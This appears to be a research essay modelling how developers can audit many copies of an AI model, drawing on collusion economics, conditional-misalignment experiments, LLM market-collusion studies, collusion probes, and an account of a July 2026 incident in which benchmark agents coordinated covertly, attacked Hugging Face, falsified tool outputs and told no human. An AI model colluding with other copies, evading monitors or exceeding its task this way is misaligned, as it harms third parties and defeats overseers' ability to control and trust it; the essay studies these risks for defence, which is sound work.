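It is doubtful that the weights settle the type at all. *The Pando Problem* argues that the weights behind a polite, helpful character could equally support a sneaky one. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found experimental evidence for something like this in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and programming answers with security flaws. Earlier work had found that training on the flawed code alone made models misbehave broadly, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

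Diluting the flawed code with other training data made misaligned answers rare on standard test questions, but they became common again when the prompt resembled the training data. Even when 90% of the training data was flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rates on the same questions rose to 25% for GPT-4o and 43% for GPT-4.1.

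In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. The researchers also gave the models that had learned from flawed code further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, but this did not remove the effect of code-related cues.

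Well-meant training can have a similar effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four small models on aligned examples from one domain, such as privacy, increased misaligned behaviour in that domain but mostly not in others. In one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, the rate of misaligned behaviour on privacy questions was 31.2% after privacy training and 13% after safety training.

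For the inspection game, these results suggest treating the type as a property of the weights and the context together. Two copies of the recipe model, one planning a fishing trip and the other a road trip, would have different types. Copies with the same cue can also have different types. Suppose both copies have a cue that makes each misaligned with probability 25%, independently of the other. Then c is 0.25, and the leader needs a rate of 16.9% to rule out joint cheating. If only one copy has the cue, c is close to zero and a rate just above 10% is enough.

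The experiments are a rough guide to such numbers, because the researchers deliberately trained most of these models on bad examples, and giving a misaligned answer to a test question is very different from weighing the odds of an audit. But the experiments do show that the same weights can pass standard tests and still behave very differently after a seemingly trivial change to the prompt.

The c in the formula is also the misaligned copy's belief about its partner, which may be wrong. A copy that is misaligned only because of something in its context may not know whether its partner has seen the same thing. Its belief may depend on what it thinks it is. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses two candidates for what counts as one mind in such systems. One is a stretch of a single session with a stable persona, and the other is all the stretches, across sessions of the same model, in which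 that persona is active. *Models differ in identity propensities* describes experiments in which models are told they are a single instance, the weights, all the instances running at once, or one of several other things. The related post *The Artificial Self* claims that such self-models affect behaviour. If so, a prompt that encourages a copy to identify with every running instance might raise c without changing the other copies.

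A developer who cannot estimate c could use the rate for perfect correlation. Her loss in the two-agent game is then 0.595, compared with 0.261 for independent types. She should be more careful about relying on correlation when she interprets her audits. If a model is misaligned only when it writes code, she cannot detect this from even a thousand clean summaries, and she can infer little about its summaries from one bad program. Fifty copies spread over five kinds of work would then have up to 2^5 = 32 type profiles, far fewer than 2^50, but she would have to audit each kind of work separately to find out which profile she faces.

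## What if the monitor colludes with the agent it monitors?

A developer who can't read everything her model produces may have another AI model read it for her. This second model is an untrusted monitor if it might be misaligned, and it might be another copy of the model it checks. So far the leader has inspected the work herself, so followers have faced the inspection rate she announced. A monitor decides whether to report what it finds, so it is a second follower.

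### A supervisor who can hide evidence

The standard economic model of this problem comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper that became a journal article in 1986. It has a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent might be a supplier with low costs, who can claim high costs and keep the difference. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the true costs. He can't forge proof, but he can hide it and say he found nothing, and the supplier may pay him to do so.

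*A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) sets out a simple version with risk-neutral players. Suppose the supplier keeps 10 if the principal never sees proof, and the supervisor finds proof 80% of the time. When he does, the supplier will pay him up to 10 to hide it. Side payments are risky and hard to arrange, so each unit paid is worth only k to the supervisor, where k is at most 1. To make him report, the principal has to offer a reward of at least 10k. If she offers exactly that, she gives up 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10k on average, which is 6 if k is 1/2 and 10 if k is 1. She would give up 10 without a supervisor, so he saves her nothing when k is 1. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (1999) likewise attributes the supervisor's value in Tirole's work to the combination of costly side payments and evidence that he can hide but not fake.

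The supervisor's reward for a report must therefore match what the agent stands to lose from it, minus what is lost when a bribe changes hands. In the survey *Collusion et information asymétrique*, Laffont (1997) derives three remedies from this condition. The principal can pay the supervisor more, reduce the agent's loss from a report, or make side deals more costly.

In the one-agent inspection game, an agent that the monitor catches gets −9 if the monitor reports it and 1 otherwise, so its stake in avoiding a report is 10. A monitor that values side payments in full needs a reward of 10 to report. But the leader may never have to pay this reward, because an agent that expects a report can choose not to cheat. The supplier in Tirole's model can't choose whether its costs are low.

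A smaller reward can deter cheating even if it doesn't prevent collusion. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of cheating, the reward is 2, and the two can make a deal only after the monitor catches the agent. The agent then has to pay a bribe of at least 2 to keep the monitor quiet. Its expected payoff from cheating is at most 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so the bribe deters it just as a fine would.

This protection is weaker if the monitor and the agent can make a deal in advance. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between agreeing to misreport what the supervisor has found and agreeing beforehand that the supervisor won't look. A monitor that expects the agent to comply expects no reward, so it gives up nothing by promising not to look. Any payment between 0 and 1 for that promise leaves both better off. But the monitor would be tempted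 to take the payment, look anyway and collect the reward, so the deal works only if something enforces the promise.

Harsher penalties raise the reward a monitor must be offered to prevent collusion. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) point out in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that a manager who faces a larger punishment can offer the auditor a larger bribe. If the leader raises the agent's loss from 9 to 19, the detection rate she needs falls from 10% to 5%, but the agent's stake rises from 10 to 20, and the reward needed to match it also doubles.

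Kofman and Lawarrée also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are costly but never collude. They find that the best contract may include random external audits. For a developer, the internal auditor might be a copy of the model and the external one a human expert.

### Setting supervisors against each other

For a principal who has no auditor she can trust, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, suggest sending two supervisors who both learn the truth. If their reports disagree, she rewards the one with evidence and punishes the other. An agent with a stake of 10 can afford to pay each supervisor at most 5. If the reward and the punishment are both above 5, each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. The principal pays no rewards when both tell the truth, so the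 scheme costs her only the second supervisor's wage. It works only if the supervisors can't communicate, and Kofman and Lawarrée warn that collusion becomes more likely if the game is repeated.

The principal could save on wages by sending the second supervisor only some of the time. But she then can't rule out collusion if the supervisors always know their position in the order, or if they never know it. This is true no matter how harsh the punishment is, as long as the reward is no larger than the agent's stake. If everyone colludes, no report contradicts another, so nobody has to fear the punishment.

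Kofman and Lawarrée's solution is to tell the second supervisor his position only some of the time. A supervisor who knows he is second knows the first has taken a bribe. He is certain to collect the reward if he tells the truth, so he demands a bribe that the agent can't profitably pay. For example, suppose the agent's stake is 10, the principal follows up half of all clean reports, and she tells the second supervisor his position half the time. A reward of 9 then prevents collusion if the punishment is above 21.

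Agents who supervise each other can collude more easily. Laffont describes a model, developed with Meleu, in which each of two agents can report on the other. If only one has something to hide, it must bribe the other to stay silent and risk exposure. If both do, they can trade favours, each staying silent about the other, which takes only a phone call. The principal may do better to ignore one agent's reports, so that this agent has no favour to offer. Misaligned copies with perfectly correlated types can always trade favours, because both have something to hide.

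*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) also recommends one-way monitoring. The principal starts with the agent whose task she finds easiest to check. That agent's reports then keep the next agent honest, and so on down a chain. The paper doesn't model collusion, but it suggests that agents higher in the chain might need incentives that outweigh the largest bribe from those below.

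All these schemes rely on the followers having separate interests. For example, a park manager relies on this when she guards one poacher's side of the park more heavily than the other's.

### What the colluders know about each other

Followers with separate interests may find it hard to agree on a deal when each has private information, because each may mislead the other to get a better share. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, study agents who can communicate and collude without knowing each other's private information, or type. Che and Kim note in a later paper that, in the settings Laffont and Martimort consider, the principal can prevent collusion at no cost if the types are uncorrelated.

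If no one colludes, the principal benefits when the agents' private information is correlated, because she can check each agent's report against the other's. Suzuki shows that when two agents' information is perfectly correlated, the principal can put them in a prisoner's dilemma and get the truth from both for free. According to Laffont, earlier work found that even a slight correlation generally lets the principal take away everything the agents gain from their private information. He calls it a paradox that the principal exploits agents best when they know each other well, since this is also when they can most easily collude.

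Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, show that the jump at slight correlation disappears once agents can collude. When the correlation is almost perfect, the principal again comes close to the full-information outcome. But this assumes that the agents negotiate without knowing each other's types. If they do know, Laffont reports, her best contract approaches the one she would offer a single agent who had all the information and maximised the sum of the agents' payoffs.

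That single agent is a merged follower. Two misaligned copies that each infer the other's type from their own are closer to a merged follower than to colluders who know little about each other. A developer should therefore not expect mistrust between misaligned copies to prevent collusion.

### How much detection an untrusted monitor adds

In the one-agent inspection game, any detection rate above 10% deters cheating. Suppose an honest monitor reads all of the agent's work and catches 80% of cheating. Suppose also that the agent and the monitor each have a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned monitor never reports a misaligned agent.

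If the monitor was built separately and its type is independent of the agent's, it is honest with probability 90%, so a misaligned agent faces a detection rate of 0.9 × 80% = 72%. If the monitor is a copy that shares the agent's type, the rate is zero. The copy is also honest with probability 90%, but only when the agent is aligned and there is no cheating to catch.

Types may also be partly correlated. Suppose the leader adds trusted random checks that catch any cheating in the outputs they cover. The table shows how many outputs she has to check this way to bring the total detection rate to 10%.

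| Correlation between types | Chance that a misaligned agent's monitor colludes | Detection by the monitor | Trusted checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 72% | None |
| 0.5 | 55% | 36% | None |
| 0.9 | 91% | 7.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 10% |

The monitor is enough on its own until the correlation exceeds about 0.86. With perfect correlation, the leader has to do the whole 10% of checking herself, as if she had no monitor. This is a small loss here, since checking 10% of an honest agent's outputs lowers her payoff by 0.1. The danger is that she relies on the copy's reports and stops checking.

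The copy's clean reports should not reassure her. Suppose a misaligned agent always cheats and no monitor flags honest work. A clean report from the separately built monitor lowers the probability that the agent is misaligned from 10% to about 3%. A clean report from the copy leaves it at 10%, because the copy would file the same report whether or not the agent is misaligned. More clean reports from the separately built monitor can't lower the probability below about 1.1%, since that monitor might collude too.

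*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) studies a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To deter collusion, she has to reward all auditors for refusing bribes, including the honest ones. If she allows collusion, the dishonest auditors weaken her deterrence. A leader with the separately built monitor can still allow collusion, because 72% is far above the 10% she needs.

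That conclusion assumes that the agent can't tell whether its monitor will collude. If it could tell, it would cheat whenever the monitor was going to stay silent. With the separately built monitor, the agent and monitor are both misaligned 1% of the time, so the leader would lose 0.1 on average, about as much as she would lose by running trusted checks on 10% of outputs. With the copy, she would lose 1 on average, so the checks would clearly be worthwhile.

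### Paying agents to report each other

The leader could instead offer a bounty. Suppose that in the two-agent inspection game she inspects each agent independently with probability 0.1. If both cheat, each expects a payoff of 1 − 10 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9² = 3.24. Now suppose an honest agent can report a partner that cheats, in which case the reporter gets a bounty of 4 and the cheater loses 9. Assume for now that honest agents notice all cheating and can prove it, and that an agent that has cheated can't claim the bounty.

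| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is honest and reports cheating | 0 | 4 |
| Agent cheats | −9 | 3.24 |

The table shows one agent's payoffs. Honesty is better in both columns, so a self-interested agent is honest whatever it expects its partner to do. If both are honest, the leader pays no bounties, and her two inspections cost 0.2. Without a bounty, she would need an inspection rate of about 29.7% to rule out joint cheating, which would cost 0.595.

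*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a "bounty pool" for AI agents that flag suspicious behaviour in others, and argues that even uncertain signals can deter such behaviour by making detection seem more likely. But if an honest agent notices only 80% of its partner's cheating, a bounty of 4 is worth 3.2 on average, slightly less than the 3.24 from joining in, so the leader would have to offer more than 4.05.

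She also has to discourage false reports. One way is to require a deposit that the reporter forfeits if the report turns out to be wrong. With a bounty of 4 and a deposit of 1, a false report has a negative expected payoff if it succeeds less than one time in five.

Bounties don't work when the two followers act as a team. If each receives the team's total payoff, joint cheating is worth 6.48 and honesty is worth 0. If one cheats and the other reports it, the team gets the bounty minus 9. A bounty of 4 would leave the team with −5, so neither follower would claim it.

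Raising the bounty above 9 lets the team profit from a staged offence, in which one member cheats so that the other can report it. At an inspection rate of 10%, the team would still prefer to cheat jointly and keep quiet unless the bounty were above 15.48. But at a rate of 30%, where joint cheating no longer pays, a bounty of 10 would give an otherwise honest team a profit of 1 per staged offence. The leader would lose 6 from the cheating and 10 from the bounty each time.

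Kofman and Lawarrée put a similar limit on rewards in their model with two supervisors, because an agent and a supervisor could share any reward above the agent's stake. *Breaking the Secret* (2026), which proposes a reporting scheme for robots and other AI agents with physical bodies, sets the reward equal to the total deposits that the reported agents forfeit. A group therefore can't make money by having one member report the others.

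Self-interested agents act like a team if they can make binding side payments. In the two-agent game, an agent that reports its partner gains 0.76 compared with joint cheating, while the partner loses 12.24, so the partner would pay the agent to stay silent. A bounty would have to exceed 15.48 to outbid the partner, which is well above the level at which staged offences become profitable. The leader therefore has to prevent such payments or make them costly, which is the last of Laffont's remedies.

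### Does a copy value its own reward or a shared goal?

One reason to expect self-interest is that developers can train it. Suppose a developer offers the bounty of 4 during training and scores each run separately, treating the partner's behaviour as fixed. A run with a cheating partner scores 4 if it reports and 3.24 on average if it joins in. Training then favours reporting, even though both runs update the same weights and the model may have no desire for rewards. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes dedicated whistleblowers whose objective rewards finding and reporting collusion. This assumes that a designer can choose what an agent pursues.

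Even a model that does want rewards may want them only for its own run, in which case its copies compete for the bounty.

A misaligned model is one whose training did not produce the aims the developer intended. If its aim is some state of the world, such as getting a particular change into a program, that aim is met no matter which copy achieves it. A bounty is then worth nothing to a copy unless it helps achieve that aim. A developer may also unintentionally train copies as a team, for instance by giving one score to a job that a writer and a reviewer complete together.

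Bounties are also a weaker incentive for a deployed copy, which may have no use for a reward once its session ends. The threat of detection may not deter AI agents much either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that collusion generally became only marginally less severe when agents were told that they would be monitored.

A copy might also be only partly self-interested. Suppose each agent in the two-agent game gives its partner's payoff a weight w, where 0 is pure self-interest and 1 is a fully shared goal. With a bounty B, reporting a cheating partner is worth B − 9w to the agent and joining in is worth 3.24(1 + w), so the agent reports if B is above 3.24 + 12.24w. When the partner is honest, cheating so that the partner can collect the bounty is worth wB − 9, so the agent stays honest if B is below 9/w.

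| Weight on the partner's payoff | Bounty must be above | Bounty must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 4.46 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 9.36 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 11.81 | 12.86 |
| 1 | 15.48 | 9 |

Some bounty works as long as w is below about 0.74, so the copies don't have to be purely selfish. But the bounty of 4 fails if w is above 0.06. A bounty of 9, the most the leader can offer without making staged offences profitable for a team, works for w up to about 0.47. She should therefore set the bounty well above the minimum for self-interested agents.

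Such a bounty still doesn't deter a misaligned team, so inspecting at 29.7% instead of 10% is worthwhile if the probability of such a team is above about 2%. A developer might think her model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and expect its copies to share a type. She should then rely on the bounty only if she is at least 79% confident that misaligned copies would put their own rewards first.

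## Do copies of one AI model coordinate in practice?

A developer who audits many copies of a model may be relying on four assumptions: that each copy chooses its action separately, that the copies cannot communicate, that each pursues its own goal, and that their errors are independent, so one copy may notice a mistake another missed. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 bears on all four assumptions, and experiments published the same year help interpret it.

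### The July 2026 incident

To measure how well its models could break into software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

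Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove confidential details from their report.

The assumption that copies cannot communicate failed first. OpenAI had given the agents no channel for messages, but they shared infrastructure on which they could leave notes. An earlier message board disappeared on 6 July, when OpenAI rebuilt the system that held it. The tests resumed the next day, and by the evening of 8 July the agents had created two new boards. The agent that started the second board did not know about the first. The second became the main board, and its first message was a request for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted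 1,188 messages there.

The two boards are also evidence about separate choice, because copies in similar positions had the same idea without communicating. Training probably made that idea more likely. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it trains models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. It believes that the habit spread to training runs without the tool, where agents sometimes left notes that others found, and that training then reinforced it. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. A developer who trains copies to cooperate on one task may therefore find that they also cooperate across tasks she wanted to keep separate.

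### Why some agents joined and others did not

Most of the copies took no part. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. Whether an agent took part depended heavily on its task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had not been solved by any model before the incident, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part if OpenAI had allowed them more reasoning.

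The inspection game may explain why impossible tasks mattered so much. The less an agent loses by being caught, the higher the audit rate needed to deter it. An agent that can't complete its task honestly fails whether it is honest or gets caught cheating, so it loses nothing by cheating, and the critical rate is 100%. Occasional audits therefore can't deter copies from cheating on such tasks unless the penalty for being caught is worse than failing.

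Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Participation rose from about 20% after one agent showed that a first break-in worked. Most of the roughly 500 agents that used the board but didn't join the attack were therefore probably not running at the right time.

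The investigators also had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials for general use | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
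| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but the top row fits the rest of their account. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer.

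OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Hundreds of copies had acted on the same false belief, which is relevant to the assumption that copies make errors independently. But the belief came from a published paper about the benchmark, and agents then repeated it on the board. We therefore can't infer from the incident how many isolated copies would have made the same mistake, only that discussion among a very large number of them did not correct it.

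Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators describe one agent that refused outright because it judged the activity malicious. Another limited what it did with stolen access but kept using it. A third asked the board whether it might email a researcher to ask for data, and dropped the plan when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. A fourth went ahead despite its doubts, reasoning that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. Their participation seems to have made it easier for the agent to justify joining in, much as one agent's cheating makes cheating more attractive to the other in the two-agent inspection game.

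No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the board were the proper authority. This suggests that a developer shouldn't count on copies to report each other without any incentive or obvious channel. It doesn't test whether bounties would work, because OpenAI had offered no reward for reporting.

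### Did the agents pursue their own goals?

Each agent started with its own task, so their goals were nominally separate. Yet many shared discoveries that did not help with their own task, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to give the others information. Those who volunteered usually had little reasoning budget left. One agent with a large budget hesitated, then agreed to end its run, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

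That remark makes the sacrifice hard to interpret, because a copy that expects nothing for itself will help if w, the weight it gives its partner's payoff, is even slightly above zero. Many of the volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so their behaviour is evidence of some concern for the group, though possibly only a little. Another agent had proposed an experiment that would help the others after it had finished. It removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the benefit too small to justify the risk to its task. That agent's w appears to have been below 1.

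Agents that seem to share a goal may sometimes just be obeying one another. OpenAI reports that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An OpenAI researcher suggested to the METR and Redwood investigators that training to collaborate could have led agents to treat such messages as instructions, but they did not investigate this. Obedience would matter to a developer choosing a bounty, because a copy that simply follows requests has no fixed w for the bounty to outweigh.

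The agents had little difficulty dividing up roles, although identical copies without labels should find this hard. They made their own labels, often from their task names. When a second agent with the founder's task arrived, it chose a name to distinguish itself from the founder. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this second agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they chose at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the second agent.

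Even so, the agents coordinated much less well than a merged follower would. Some ignored requests to wait, and some interfered with each other's work. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. A leader who models such a group as a merged follower will overestimate its coordination, but that is safer than underestimating it if she wants a guarantee.

The rates from the incident shouldn't be applied directly to deployed models, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and never intended to release the research model. In a later test, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The record is also imperfect. Agents falsified tool outputs in at least 96 transcripts, although every case the investigators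 found was a small and obvious test.

### Collusion with and without a prompt

An experimenter who tells agents to collude learns how well they can do it. To learn whether they would do it anyway, she has to leave the instruction out. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, make this distinction precise for groups that are supposed to work together. Each agent in their model acts as if it were maximising

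(1 − λ) × the group's objective + λ × the coalition's objective,

where a coalition is two or more agents with a hidden aim in common. An agent with λ = 0 is fully cooperative, and one with λ = 1 ignores the group. Collusion is prompted if the instructions give the agents a λ above 0. It is unprompted if the instructions set λ to 0 but the agents behave as if it were higher.

Nakamura and colleagues gave agents tasks such as sharing out software jobs and transferring patients between hospitals. The agents discuss the task over several rounds before acting. To look for unprompted collusion, the researchers gave two agents with no hidden aim a private channel alongside the public one. They tried this with nineteen models and report that most tended to collude.

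The paper bears mainly on the assumption of no communication, because it concerns what agents do once they have a channel. It is weaker evidence that the agents share a hidden goal. In its example of an unprompted private message, one agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplicating work. Such coordination would usually be welcome, and the message is a problem only if the pair's private arrangement makes the whole group do worse.

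A fall in the group's payoff isn't enough to show collusion either. If two agents bring the group's score down from its usual 10 to 8, they may have been serving a hidden aim, or they may both have misread the schedule. Nakamura and colleagues therefore combine a measure of the coalition's advantage, based on the agents' actions, with another language model's assessment of their messages.

These two measures often disagree. In what the paper calls "collusion on paper", agents use their messages to plan collusion but then often choose harmless actions. This may be because they coordinate badly or because the plan is not feasible. Developers would overestimate the damage if they read only the messages, and would miss the attempt if they looked only at the actions.

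### Rival firms that never talk

Experiments on markets test whether separate goals are enough to prevent collusion. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. Suppose two firms can each make two products at no cost, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total quantity sold. If both firms sell both products, each makes 4 units of each and earns 32. If they divide the market, each makes 6 units of a different product and earns 36. But either firm could then earn 45 by also selling 3 units of its rival's product, so dividing the market is not an equilibrium if they play once. If they play repeatedly, each may keep to its own product because it expects the other to retaliate.

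In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues ran a market of this kind with pairs of language models as the firms. They tested six pairings, three of a model with itself and three of different models, and did 90 runs under each set of rules. The design follows earlier work in which models with a memory of past rounds learned to divide markets without exchanging messages or being told to collude.

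| Rules | Share of runs with severe collusion | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Market incentives only | 50% | 3.1 |
| Written ban on collusion | No reliable improvement | No reliable improvement |
| Published rules with enforced sanctions | 5.6% | 1.8 |

The sanctions reduced severe collusion from 45 runs to 5. Firms colluded even though they had separate profits to maximise and no message channel. The pooled results can't show whether shared weights make collusion easier, because half the pairings were between different models.

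The written ban had surprisingly little effect, given that most models in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues obeyed a plain command even without a penalty. The ban may have been harder to apply than that command. A purchasing assistant can see whether a vendor is certified, but a firm that gradually specialises in one product may never recognise that it is colluding.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* found a similar result when firms set prices instead of quantities. Its agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They tended to keep prices above the competitive level even when prompted not to collude. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4 did this only with a written memory, but the reasoning models did so without one.

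The market was small and closed, with the same rivals in every round, which may have encouraged this behaviour. The paper argues that real markets often have stable competitors and predictable demand too, and that these make collusion easier. That seems right for some industries, but it is less relevant to a developer whose copies each handle one job and keep no record of earlier ones, because those copies can't learn from past rounds or retaliate in future ones. In a 2025 test, isolated copies of one model converged without communicating only 3.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence about later models.

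The pricing experiments also cast doubt on written reasoning as evidence of intent. When the researchers steered agents towards either extreme collusion or strong competition, another language model that read their reasoning could not tell which. In the OpenAI incident, by contrast, agents wrote openly about cheating. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of those runs, and it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Reading an agent's reasoning may thus work well for catching break-ins, which the agent has to plan, but badly for catching collusion that consists of not cutting a price.

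### Do detectors find the decision or the instruction?

A developer might instead look for signs of collusion inside the model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text). Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen colluder above a randomly chosen honest agent. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Some published probes for collusion have scored close to 1.

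In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue that these scores are misleading because every colluder in the tests had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could score well just by recognising the instruction. They built a benchmark of 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews that includes agents who receive the instruction and refuse it. Each committee has three to eight members, who talk for four rounds and then vote.

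| What the probe had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers, using a published probe | 0.46 |
| Colluders from refusers, using a probe trained on both | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 |
| Agents that freely chose to join from those that refused, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into their weights from honest ones, with no instruction | 0.995 |

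In the fourth row's experiment, Mohsin and Rahman gave the agents the same prompt and let each decide separately whether to collude. Some joined and others refused, so the prompt alone did not determine what an agent did. This is evidence against assuming that copies always make the same choice. The last row is closer to the case of perfectly correlated types, because the goal is in the weights. The probe's high score there is encouraging, but Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that it may be detecting some other trace of the training that implanted the goal.

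Scoring a detector after the vote can also inflate its score. A rule that looks only for votes in favour of the colluders' preferred option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, when it is too late to prevent the harm, and detects nothing before it. Reading the public discussion doesn't help much either. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. Even a detector given every agent's public position caught only 5% of attempts when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of honest discussions.

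At the same threshold, the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts. Mohsin and Rahman call this weak, and an alarm is weak evidence of collusion. If one discussion in a thousand involves collusion, only about one alarm in 23 will be correct. But a 45% catch rate could be more than enough to deter collusion. In the two-agent inspection game, a leader who always catches both agents or neither needs a catch rate of 35.7% to deter joint cheating. A developer who followed up every alarm with a reliable check would exceed that rate. The reader of public positions, with a catch rate of 5%, would not deter even a lone agent.

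This comparison assumes that the detection rate stays the same after she announces the monitor, but it may not. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Das and colleagues in which the researchers warned colluders that a probe was monitoring them. The probe then detected fewer of them at a fixed threshold.

### Shared errors without shared intent

Two copies may let the same bad output through by mistake. Suppose each of two monitors misses 20% of flawed work. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 4% of flawed work. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, this rises to 12%. With perfect correlation it is 20%, and the second monitor catches nothing that the first one misses.

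Different models already make many of the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They also found that a language model used as a judge gives higher scores to models similar to itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

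Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers would tempt almost anyone. But it still makes a second opinion less useful to a developer, and copies of one model presumably give the same wrong answers even more often than different models do.

Shared blind spots and collusion call for different responses. A reward for reporting can lead a colluding monitor to report flaws it would otherwise let pass, but it can't make a monitor notice a flaw it is unable to detect. A monitor with a blind spot should miss the same flaw in anyone's work, whereas a colluding monitor has a reason to let it pass only when it expects to benefit. A developer could try to tell the two apart by planting known flaws in work from different sources, although a monitor that recognised the test might behave honestly throughout.

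Shared errors needn't weaken deterrence much. If a misaligned agent can't predict which flaws its monitor will overlook, it still faces an 80% chance of detection, far above the 10% that is enough to deter it in the one-agent inspection game. Honest mistakes are the larger danger, because the monitor may miss the same mistakes the agent does.

Wijk and colleagues faced this problem themselves. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed a lie.

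## What can a leader guarantee if she cannot rule out collusion?

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission, while most of the others took no part. A developer who can't predict whether copies of a model will collude can still calculate the worst outcome an audit policy could have. That outcome depends heavily on what she assumes about the copies, so a guarantee means little unless she states her assumptions.

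The assumption about the followers should cover what they want, how far they can coordinate and what they know when they act. These determine which joint actions the followers might take in response to a policy. The policy guarantees the leader her lowest expected payoff over those actions. Her best guarantee is the highest such value that her policies can reach or come arbitrarily close to. A weaker assumption allows more joint actions, so it can lower the guarantee but never raise it.

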